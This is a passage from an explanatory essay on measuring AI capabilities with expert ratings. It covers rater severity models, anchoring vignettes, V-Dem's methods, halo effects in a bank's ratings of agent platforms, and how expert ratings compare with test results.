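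| Central tendency | 1% | 17% | 70% | 11% | 1% |

The neutral rater is most likely to give this system level 3, and the strict rater level 2. We learn little from a 3 given by the rater with central tendency, because that person gives level 3 to systems of very different quality.

Software estimates the capabilities, thresholds and severities by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable, usually with the average severity fixed at 0. A "neutral" rater is therefore only average for the panel, and may still be too strict or too lenient.

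*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends models of this kind for AI evaluation because they can estimate differences between graders and between AI systems at the same time. The models also estimate the distances between levels instead of assuming them to be equal. But those estimates rely on raters' random errors being equally large across the whole scale. If raters often waver between levels 3 and 4 but never between 2 and 4, the model will treat level 3 as covering a wide range of capability. This will be a mistake if raters just make smaller errors in that part of the scale.

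### The many-facet Rasch model

Testing organisations often use a close relative, the many-facet Rasch model. A "facet" is anything that systematically affects a rating, such as the rater or the criterion (accuracy or coherence, for instance). The model is

log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = capability − difficulty of the criterion − rater's severity − threshold for level k.

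The main difference between the two models is that the ordinal model above is cumulative, comparing level k or higher with everything below k, while the Rasch model compares level k only with the level just below it. The Rasch model also includes the criterion's difficulty, but an analyst could add that to the ordinal model too.

The cumulative and Rasch models are identical on a scale with two levels, but with more levels the same thresholds give different probabilities. Take a three-level scale with thresholds of 0 for level 2 and 1 for level 3, a neutral rater, a criterion of difficulty 0 and a system with a capability of 0.5. In the cumulative model, the probability of level 2 or higher is 0.62. In the Rasch model, 0.62 is the probability of level 2 given that the rating is 1 or 2, and the probability of level 2 or higher is 0.73. Analysts therefore can't take thresholds from one model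 and use them in the other.

The Rasch model can also reveal a badly designed scale. In the cumulative model, thresholds have to rise from level to level, since a system can't be more likely to get "4 or higher" than "3 or higher", but Rasch thresholds can come out in the wrong order. If the threshold for level 4 is above the threshold for level 5, level 4 isn't the most likely rating at any capability, and the designers should probably rewrite that level or merge it with a neighbouring one. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a hate speech survey whose designers reduced a question about genocide from five answers to two after finding that its thresholds didn't work for human raters.

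Agreement coefficients do not always reveal this problem. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same survey, the thresholds for the question about violence were badly out of order, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758.

### Why raters must share targets

Neither model can correct for severity unless raters have enough targets in common. Suppose four raters each have time to rate two of four systems, and the organisers divide the work like this:

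| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Rater 3 | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 4 | – | – | 2 | 3 |

C and D may have lower ratings because they are weaker than A and B or because Raters 3 and 4 are stricter than Raters 1 and 2. Each system has two matching ratings, but these don't show which explanation is right, because in the model a rating depends only on capability minus severity. If we add 1 to the capabilities of C and D and 1 to the severities of Raters 3 and 4, every predicted probability stays the same. Collecting more ratings in the same pattern wouldn't separate the two explanations.

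Now suppose the organisers use the same number of ratings but arrange them in a ring:

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Rater 2 | – | 4 | 3 | – |
| Rater 3 | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 4 | 2 | – | – | 3 |

Raters 1 and 2 agree about B. Rater 3 is one level stricter than Rater 2 about C, and Rater 4 is one level stricter than Rater 1 about A. The two 3s for system D come from these stricter raters, so Raters 1 and 2 would probably have given it a 4. D is therefore as good as B, although the first design made it look worse.

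Each comparison in the ring depends on a single pair of ratings, which is too little if raters make random errors. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but stress that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never overlap. A practical solution is for everyone to rate a small common set and then divide up the rest. The hate speech survey had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments, and its original scale was built on 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each.

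Strictness is harder to correct for on the OECD's scales, because each has only one real target, current AI. If an expert puts AI at level 2 for creativity and colleagues put it at level 3, the panel can't tell whether the expert is strict or has a lower opinion of current AI unless its members also rate something else.

### Anchoring vignettes

When raters have no real targets in common, they can all rate the same hypothetical ones. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical cases that everyone rates on the same scale as the real case. Since everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in their ratings show how they use the scale.

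King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election and had promised to deal with the problem, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

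Judging by the raw answers, the Chinese respondents seemed to have more say in government than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed this result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

The simplest correction needs no statistical model. The analyst replaces each rater's rating of the real case with its position among that rater's ratings of the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below the lowest vignette, equal to it, between it and the middle one, and so on up to above the highest.

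For social interaction, a panel might rate a kiosk that plays fixed greetings, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations but misses hints, and a robot that can tell from body language who wants to speak in a meeting. Three raters might then respond as follows:

| | Kiosk | Chatbot | Robot | Real system | Position of real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 (between chatbot and robot) |
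| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 (between chatbot and robot) |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 (equal to chatbot) |

Raters 1 and 2 gave the real system different levels but placed it in the same position. Raters 1 and 3 both gave it a 3 but disagreed about whether it is better than the chatbot. This method uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't matter how far apart they are, but it loses information when there are ties. If a rater gives a 4 to the chatbot, the robot and the real system, the real system could be at position 4, 5 or 6.

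The method depends on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, which means that each person applies the same standards to the vignettes as to the real case. An expert might violate it by trusting a vignette's description of a chatbot while suspecting that a real product's makers had tuned it for demonstrations. The second is vignette equivalence, which means that everyone understands a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. The description "Notices that the user is upset" would violate it if one expert imagined a system that detects swear words and another imagined one that reads faces. A pilot test can catch some of these problems, because experts who understand the vignettes in the same way should usually rank them in the same order.

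### How V-Dem combines experts' ratings

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) combines rater models with vignettes to rate political conditions in 182 countries, with the help of more than 5,000 experts. For one question, experts rate how free a country's people are from political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic killing) to 4 (none). About five experts independently answer each question about a country.

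Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out the method. It is a cumulative model, but it uses the normal distribution instead of log-odds and gives every expert their own thresholds and their own typical error:

probability of level k or higher = Φ((true value − expert's threshold for k) / expert's typical error).

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. An expert with a typical error of 0.25 gives level k or higher 98% of the time. An expert with a typical error of 5 does so 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. The model gives more weight to experts with small errors when it combines the ratings.

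V-Dem's main difficulty is that most of its experts know only one country, so it has the failing design, with 182 separate groups of raters. V-Dem connects these groups in three ways.

One way to correct for differences in strictness is to find experts who can rate a second country over a long period. *Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports between 600 and 700 of these "bridge coders", but says that even this many isn't enough to make countries fully comparable.

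The second is to use vignettes, which need no knowledge of any real country. V-Dem treats each vignette as an extra country that many experts have rated, and its model uses those ratings to estimate the experts' thresholds instead of using the simple seven-position method. When experts disagree too much about how to order the vignettes for a question, V-Dem writes new ones. In 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the vignettes.

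The third is to make assumptions. The model assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds and that countries' average thresholds differ only moderately. Pemstein and colleagues call the exact amount of variation they allow somewhat arbitrary. The model also starts from the experts' average rating for each country and adjusts it only when there is evidence that their standards differ. An earlier approach started every country from the same middle value, which produced odd results. For 2013–2014, the Netherlands' estimate fell even though all the experts agreed that the country was free from political killings. The current approach avoids this problem, but it corrects little where there are few links between experts, even if their standards differ a lot.

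V-Dem also avoids counting the same agreement many times. If five experts give a country a 4 for every year from 1950 to 2010, each expert has probably made one judgement about the whole period, not 61. V-Dem treats such a stretch as a single observation, so that the experts don't look more reliable than they are. The same problem could arise in AI evaluation if a rater formed an opinion of a chatbot from its first few answers and gave the next 50 the same score.

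Standards can also change between generations of raters. V-Dem asks its experts on the nineteenth century to also rate 1900 to 1920, and many of them give higher scores for those years than experts on the modern period do. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less free before 1900, so the historians have lower standards. New experts on the modern period now also rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they have the same frame of reference as their predecessors.

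The OECD could copy this idea with little extra work. When a new panel updates the capability levels, it could start by re-rating the AI of November 2024. If the new panel rated that AI one level higher than the old panel did, a one-level rise since November 2024 would probably reflect a change in the raters rather than in AI.

### New rankings for old summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested whether a rater model would change the conclusions of an AI evaluation. They used ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of models that summarize news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a method that copied an article's first three sentences.

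Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed strong central tendency. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement was modest, with a quadratic weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50, depending on the criterion.

| | Best AI models by average rating | Best AI models after the many-facet Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
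| First | T5, trained on examples | Two models trained with human feedback, one large and one small |
| Next | A model trained on summaries from the same news sites | T5 |
| Next | The large model trained with human feedback | The model trained on summaries from the same news sites |

After the correction, the two models trained with human feedback also outranked the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the large model's rise to the severe raters who had scored it, including Rater 10. Models not trained for the task stayed near the bottom.

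Severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so each source should have faced a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, and differences in severity should have largely cancelled out. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a statistical model with no terms for raters, the large human-feedback model still moved from third place to second among the AI models.

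A more serious problem is that they had to fit the rater model separately to each source because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits can put the zero point of the scale in a different place for each source, a problem similar to the one with the two groups of raters in the failing design. They present the work as a proof of concept, which seems right, because it shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the choice of statistical model but is weak evidence that the new ranking is correct.

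### Small panels, changing standards and shared errors

A small panel provides too little data for a detailed correction. If 11 experts rate five systems, a model that gives each expert four separate thresholds has to estimate 44 thresholds and five capabilities from 55 ratings. V-Dem can estimate separate thresholds for each expert only because it has many more ratings and makes strong assumptions. With a small panel, it would be better to estimate one severity for each expert, though even that estimate would be rough.

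Estimates of the difference in strictness between two raters are rough when the raters share few targets. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries on a five-point scale. After accounting for summary quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, the model's predictions were still typically off by 0.89 points. With errors of that size, the gap between two raters' averages would have a standard error of about 0.56 on five shared targets and about 0.18 on 50. With only five, one rater could easily appear a full level stricter than another by luck.

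Severity may also be too unstable to correct. The formula gives each rater one severity for all targets, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that severity can depend on the target and on what the rater has seen before. Someone who has just rated three excellent chatbots may be harsh on an ordinary one. In the summarization data, raters' estimated severity varied between sources, though some estimates came from small samples. Giving each rater the targets in a different random order would at least stop the same system from always following the excellent ones. As the Stanford AIMS Lab explains, organisers can't separate a rater's harshness towards one system from random error unless that person rates it more than once.

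Some apparent differences in strictness are disagreements about what to measure, as on the OECD's 2021 numeracy panel. A rater model would have treated the panel's pessimists as strict raters and adjusted both groups' ratings towards a common standard, producing an estimate for a kind of system that neither group had in mind. Organisers should therefore ask raters for their reasons before correcting their ratings.

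Neither a rater model nor a reliability coefficient can detect an error that all the raters share. If good prose leads most experts to overrate chatbots, weighting experts by reliability can make the error worse, because the model estimates reliability from how well each expert's ratings fit with the others'. An expert who isn't swayed by the prose may therefore appear unreliable and be given less weight.

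Vignettes may not solve this problem either. A short written description of a chatbot lacks the charm of a live conversation, so experts may judge the description accurately and still overrate the real system.

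## Do raters judge separate capabilities or one overall impression?

Raters usually judge partly by separate capabilities and partly by an overall impression, and their ratings rarely show how much each contributed. If a panel gives an AI product high ratings for memory, planning and security, the product may be good at all three, or the panel may have liked the demonstration and raised every rating. Raising every rating because of a general impression is called a halo effect, and a single striking trait can also cause it.

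### A lecturer with two manners

Thorndike (1920) named the halo effect after studying ratings in the United States army. The rating form asked superiors to score physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character separately, and the instructions emphatically told them to judge each one independently. In the ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence still correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of a person as generally good or generally inferior and let this feeling influence their judgment of each quality.

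The correlations alone don't prove that raters judge one overall impression, because fitter cadets may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, that kept the traits the same and changed only the overall impression. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who spoke English with a noticeable accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards students. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version.

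On an eight-point scale, the students' average liking for the lecturer was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but almost nobody in the second group did. When 34 other students watched without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions, so the difference did not come from his smiling more in the warm one. The silent films couldn't test the accent, so the accent result assumes that he spoke the same way in both versions.

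The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those asked said their liking for the lecturer had not influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking panel members whether an overall impression swayed their ratings is therefore a poor way to check for this effect.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish this result from a weaker kind of halo effect, in which people guess at traits they know little about. The students could see and hear everything they had to rate, but a panel at a product demonstration often can't, so both kinds can affect its ratings.

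### Ten platforms in three tiers

The bank's evaluation of agent platforms is a good test case because Ali and colleagues published every average mark and suspected a halo effect themselves. The evaluation covered nine dimensions: reflection (whether a platform detects and corrects its own errors), tool use, memory, planning, coordination of several agents, ease of use, support for open protocols, quantitative performance, and evaluation and explainability.

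The three workloads were counterparty credit risk (the risk that a trading partner fails to pay), answering questions from retrieved documents, and automating office processes. For credit risk, the panel assessed whether a platform could adapt to a specialised field, not whether its answers were correct. The vendors supplied the figures for accuracy, speed and cost.

| Platform | Total out of 90 | Highest mark | Lowest mark |
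|---|---|---|---|
| H2O.ai | 69.2 | Evaluation, 8.44 | Tool use and protocols, 7.22 |
| Google | 67.1 | Coordination, 8.86 | Ease of use, 6.00 |
| Microsoft | 63.0 | Protocols, 8.17 | Ease of use, 5.00 |
| Writer | 63.0 | Ease of use, 7.57 | Evaluation, 6.43 |
| Letta | 61.7 | Memory, 7.86 | Evaluation, 6.29 |
| Glean | 43.0 | Protocols, 5.33 | Reflection, 4.00 |
| CrewAI | 41.6 | Ease of use, 5.70 | Memory, 3.60 |
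| UiPath | 41.4 | Ease of use, 6.40 | Planning, coordination and performance, 4.00 |
| Portia AI | 37.0 | Ease of use, 5.67 | Reflection and evaluation, 2.33 |
| Squid AI | 32.0 | Coordination, 4.00 | Reflection and tool use, 3.33 |

Ali and colleagues divide the platforms into three tiers: the top five, the next three and the last two. The gap between Letta and Glean is 18.7 points, far more than the 7.5-point spread within the top five.

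Eight of the nine dimensions correlated with the total at 0.93 or more. The exception was ease of use, at 0.66. To summarise how closely the dimensions moved together, Ali and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the dimensions' variances / variance of the total),

where k is the number of dimensions. If the dimensions varied independently across platforms, the variance of the total would equal the sum of their variances, and alpha would be 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more. For the bank's marks, the sum is 25.9 and the variance of the total is 198.8, so alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 25.9/198.8) = 0.98.

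Ali and colleagues argue that capabilities as different as memory and protocol support should not correlate so closely across products with such different origins. They infer a halo effect and estimate that the panel measured about one and a half distinct qualities instead of nine.

### What an alpha of 0.98 can show

Alpha depends on the number of dimensions as well as how strongly they correlate. If all dimensions have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of raters and the correlation between dimensions in place of a single rater's reliability. With nine dimensions, an average correlation of 0.5 is enough to give an alpha of 0.90. The bank's alpha of 0.98 requires an average correlation of about 0.84, which is high, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain it.

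Nearly all of the consistency in the published marks comes from the gap between the top five platforms and the bottom five. The average correlation between two dimensions is 0.83 across all ten platforms, but 0.33 among the top five alone and 0.38 among the bottom five. Correlations usually shrink when targets are more alike, and five platforms are too few for precise figures, but the panel evidently distinguished between capabilities when it liked two platforms about equally. For example, it gave Google almost three points more for coordination than for ease of use.

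A halo effect could still explain the gap, but so could real differences between the platforms. A platform built on a weak language model will probably plan badly, choose the wrong tools and miss its own errors. A company with more engineers can improve all of these at once. The dimensions also overlap, since a platform that forgets its instructions can't carry out a long plan.

Averaging over raters also raises the correlations. If two capabilities correlate at 0.9 across platforms, and each rater's marks contain random error with as much variance as the real differences, one rater's marks for the two will correlate at 0.9 / (1 + 1) = 0.45. Averaging nine raters cuts the error variance to a ninth, which raises the correlation to 0.9 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.81 without any halo effect. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) found a similar pattern in ratings of computer-generated stories.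 The criteria correlated at only about 0.41 on average across individual stories, but whole systems tended to be better or worse than their rivals on every criterion.

Having different panels rate different platforms may have added to the effect. Ali and colleagues infer from the decimals that between about three and ten people rated each platform. If a platform happened to have strict raters, all nine of its marks would be lower, and the averages would seem to show a halo effect even though the cause was the raters' severity.

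The bank's reasons for trusting its tiers are also weaker than they seem. The panel reached the same ranking in discussion, but, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, the same people produced both rankings. The tiers held under two alternative weightings, one favouring governance and the other developers. But when nine dimensions rank the platforms almost identically, changing their weights can hardly change the tiers, whether or not the marks are right.

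Some halo effect is likely because the panel judged all nine dimensions from the same polished presentations. Its size is unknown, and nobody can now check whether each panel member judged the dimensions separately, because the bank didn't keep individual marks.

### True halo and illusory halo

In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, the correlation between traits that really go together, from illusory halo, the correlation that raters add. A set of ratings contains both, and a high correlation doesn't show which is responsible.

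Random error can hide a halo effect. In the example with a true correlation of 0.9, suppose each rater also forms a personal impression of each platform, unrelated to its quality, and adds it to both marks. If random error has the same variance as the real differences, and this impression has half as much, one rater's marks correlate at (0.9 + 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.56. Because this is well below 0.9, an analyst who knew the true correlation might conclude that there was no halo effect, or even a negative one.

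*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes whose true correlations between aspects of performance varied widely. The raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed the data and found support for the idea that inaccurate ratings can hide a halo effect that is really there, as may have happened in this experiment. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) also found that the error raters add is unrelated to how strongly the traits really correlate.

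Illusory halo is easiest to see, and most harmful, when a system's capabilities are uneven, as they often are in AI systems. If a chatbot writes very well but plans very badly, an employer needs to know both facts, and a halo effect would lead raters to score both capabilities as "fairly good".

Psychologists have found illusory halo hard to measure. Balzer and Sulsky, in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992), reported that researchers had no agreed definition of it. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because the indices mix true and illusory halo. Their criticism seems right for any index based only on correlations between marks, including Cronbach's alpha.

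### Residual halo

An analyst who has individual marks can at least remove part of the true halo. Residual halo is the correlation that remains between a rater's scores on different traits after a model adjusts for the target's estimated quality and the rater's severity.

The analyst first fits a rater model to the whole panel's marks and uses it to calculate the mark expected from each rater for each target on each trait. The residual is the actual mark minus the expected mark. The analyst then correlates a rater's residuals on one trait with the same rater's residuals on another, and averages these correlations over all pairs of traits. With nine traits there are 36 pairs.

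Suppose two members of a large panel rate four platforms on memory and planning, and Rater A is one point stricter than Rater B. Residuals are in brackets.

| Platform | A: expected | A: memory | A: planning | B: expected | B: memory | B: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) | 3 | 4 (+1) | 4 (+1) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 (−2) | 3 (−1) | 5 | 4 (−1) | 6 (+1) |
| 3 | 5 | 7 (+2) | 6 (+1) | 6 | 7 (+1) | 5 (−1) |
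| 4 | 7 | 6 (−1) | 6 (−1) | 8 | 7 (−1) | 7 (−1) |

Rater B's marks for memory and planning correlate at 0.45, but the platforms' overall quality explains all of that correlation. After accounting for it, B's residuals correlate at 0. Rater A's residuals correlate at 0.95, so when A rates a platform's memory higher than expected, A usually rates its planning higher than expected too.

Rater A could still be right. A may have noticed that Platform 3 was better all round than colleagues thought. Memory and planning may also be more closely related than the other traits the panel rated, in which case adjusting for a single overall quality score won't remove all of their real overlap.

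A halo effect common to the whole panel does not show up in the residuals, and neither does any other error that all the raters share. Ali and colleagues suspected this kind of halo effect, so measuring residual halo might not have detected it even if the bank had kept every mark.

Residual halo also depends on whose scores go into the statistical model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that residual halo for people scoring student essays was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human raters, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included language models. One likely reason is that when two people are the only raters, their shared opinion of an essay largely determines its estimated quality. When eleven language models are added, their scores largely determine the estimate, and the people's shared opinion counts as a deviation from it. Residual halo figures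 from different studies are therefore not comparable.

An analyst also cannot measure a rater's halo once and subtract it from later ratings, as they can with severity. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that halo errors were highly unstable in the laboratory. The average stability coefficient was 0.20 when the rated behaviour changed and 0.18 when the people being rated changed as well.

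### How to isolate illusory halo

An experiment can isolate illusory halo by changing the impression while keeping the capability the same, as Nisbett and Wilson did. The bank could have recorded one platform doing a fixed set of tasks, then added a confident commentary to one copy and a hesitant one to another. If it had randomly assigned panel members to the two copies, any difference in their marks for memory would have come from the commentary.

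Another design is to damage one capability and check whether the marks for others change. Suppose engineers switch off a platform's long-term memory and confirm by testing that its protocol support still works. Raters who see the damaged version correctly give it 3 for memory instead of 7. If they also give it 6 for protocol support instead of 7, that one-point drop is illusory halo, and it is a quarter of the drop for memory. The engineers would need tasks in which memory doesn't affect how the protocols work, because otherwise protocol support might really have got worse.

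In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check AI-written texts for ten types of error. To test whether the crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers paired some texts with the wrong prompt. The instructions said that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factuality. The crowdworkers rightly marked the mismatched texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed a poor first impression and then expected to find mistakes.

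### Confident answers seem accurate

The same study tested whether tone affects judgements of accuracy. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
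|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the confident answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in the confident answers less than a third as often. The researchers' judgements are imperfect, and the cautious answers were shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, but neither explains why the crowdworkers ranked the two kinds of answer in the opposite order. Complex vocabulary had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, so confidence seems to matter more than sounding educated.

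*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related halo effect from fluency. People tend to believe statements that are easy to read, and language models write very readable prose. Of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals, nine used rating scales based on people's perceptions to judge whether AI answers were correct and complete. A doctor who skims a smooth paragraph about drug doses may rate it highly without checking the doses.

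Decoration such as emojis may have a similar influence. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed ratings of emotionally expressive text from eight AI systems and found that the number of emojis a system used correlated at 0.90 with its average rating. Each extra emoji was associated with a rise of about 0.16 points. This is weaker evidence than Hosking and colleagues' experiment because nobody added or removed emojis to test their effect, and some raters may reasonably consider emojis part of expressing emotion.

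### Names and labels

A name can give a rater an impression before they have seen any of the work. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes an earlier study in which teachers gave the same compositions higher grades under popular first names, such as David, than under unusual ones, such as Hubert.

Most experiments with AI have changed whether a text appears to come from a person or a machine. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people who saw no labels slightly preferred AI-written texts. When the researchers added correct labels, scores for the human texts rose by 26% to 35%, depending on the task. Scores also rose for AI texts falsely labelled as human. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice, which averaged 3.91 for quality with a human label and 3.60 with an AI label. Advice actually written by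 AI outscored advice written by people by about twice that difference.

Labels don't always affect people's judgments. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports an experiment in which labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought a message was, although 92% believed the label. Perhaps people rely less on the source when they already have views on the subject.

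A rater's penalty for AI in general would do little harm when every target is an AI system, because it would affect them all. Expectations about particular products are a bigger risk when a panel compares them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) falsely told some people that an AI was using their webcam to adapt a word puzzle to them. This changed how they rated performance, but their error rate did not differ significantly. A famous company's name might raise expectations in the same way. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names of AI products and found large effects, but its raters were language models, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

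The bank's panel knew whose products it was watching. It gave its highest marks for coordination and protocol support to Google and Microsoft, which promote open standards for connecting agents, and its highest mark for memory to Letta, which grew out of a research project on memory. These marks may reflect real strengths, but people who had read about the companies beforehand would probably have given similar ones.

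### Remedies

Telling raters to judge each trait independently is not enough to make them do so. The army and Hosking and colleagues both gave this instruction emphatically, but their raters still did not judge the traits separately.

Rating one dimension at a time is a better start. The panel would rate all ten platforms on memory, then all ten on planning, so that raters don't give a platform's memory and planning marks one right after the other. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of generated-text evaluation, reports that separate tasks reduce the correlations between criteria but cost more because raters have to do several tasks. Sunkavalli found that when language models are the raters, scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halves residual halo.

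A lower correlation isn't automatically an improvement, since tired or careless raters also produce low correlations. Separating the ratings is most convincing when it removes a source of influence. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowdworkers rated how natural a sentence sounded without seeing the data it was meant to express, so they couldn't mark it down for omissions. Separate scoring sheets don't do this for a panel that has watched an hour-long demonstration, because the raters still remember the demonstration when they fill in each sheet.

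Ali and colleagues propose specialist sub-panels, with different people rating different dimensions, so that a person's opinion of a platform's planning can't affect their mark for its memory. But if all the sub-panels attend the same demonstration, they may share the same impression, and their marks will still rise and fall together. Having three raters for each of nine dimensions would also take 27 people, while the bank apparently had no more than about ten for any platform. The OECD's scales have some of this protection because different teams worked on them, although every team had presumably used ChatGPT.

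Ali and colleagues' most useful proposal is to require separate evidence for each dimension. For memory, raters could examine what a platform stored after one session and whether it retrieved the right item in the next. For reflection, they could read logs of what the platform did after a tool failed. Elangovan and colleagues similarly recommend splitting a text answer into individual facts and checking each one. A confident tone has little influence on a rater who is checking whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams.

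Vendors would supply their best logs, so the buyer should choose the tasks and run them on its own equipment, as Ali and colleagues also recommend. This is more work than attending a presentation, and for a capability like creativity it may be unclear what would count as separate evidence.

Hiding names is easy when raters judge text, and there is little reason not to do it. It is harder with whole products, which raters can recognize from their screens and terminology, though raters could work from logs with the branding removed. Hiding names doesn't stop an answer's polish from influencing raters. It wouldn't have helped Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who already didn't know which model wrote each answer.

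For decisions with serious consequences, Ali and colleagues would also add pass/fail tests before any scoring. A platform that lets an agent make unauthorised payments would be rejected, however high its marks for planning. Raters charmed by a demonstration could still give a platform extra points, but those points couldn't make up for a failed security test.

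## Do expert ratings match what AI systems do when tested?

Experts' ratings match test results only roughly. In the OECD's one direct comparison, experts' average ratings correctly predicted a language model's result on 13 of 16 school-science questions, but predicting that it would solve every question would have been right for 12. In later studies, experts mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks but greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

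### What counts as evidence of validity

The most direct evidence that a rating is valid is agreement with a test. If experts think AI can answer a question, someone can give the question to an AI system and mark the answer. The experts shouldn't know the result when they give their ratings, since they might just repeat it.

When no test of a capability exists, researchers can compare the expert ratings with another measure of it. For example, the OECD's two measures of AI's ability to do occupational tasks agreed on some tasks and differed on others. A mismatch shows that at least one measure is wrong or that the two measure different things, but it doesn't show which. Agreement can also mislead if similar experts produced both measures.

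Researchers can also check whether ratings rise when AI is known to have improved. This check is better for finding bad ratings, such as the implausible fall in the OECD's numeracy ratings, than for confirming good ones. Staneva takes the rise in the OECD's literacy ratings after large language models arrived as a sign that the experts had a solid grasp of the task. But the experts had presumably heard about those models, and someone who knew only that GPT-3 was impressive would also have given higher ratings in 2021.

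Staneva also treats uncertainty as a warning sign. In most of the OECD's studies with education tests, at least a fifth of the experts gave uncertain ratings on between 39% and 54% of the questions. The exception was the 2021 numeracy survey, at 18%, but its panel split into optimists and pessimists, so experts who feel sure of their ratings aren't necessarily right.

### School science

In 2022 the OECD asked experts how confident they were that AI could answer 20 science questions from PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. Most of the questions were mainly text, and they covered subjects such as nutrition, disease control and climate change.

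Twelve core experts, who had worked on the OECD's earlier studies, received the questions in advance, rated them online and discussed the results in a meeting. The 33 new experts recruited for the OECD's larger panel had a month to complete the survey. They didn't see the questions beforehand or have any contact with each other.

| Difficulty for students | Average confidence, 12 core experts | Average confidence, 33 new experts |
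|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

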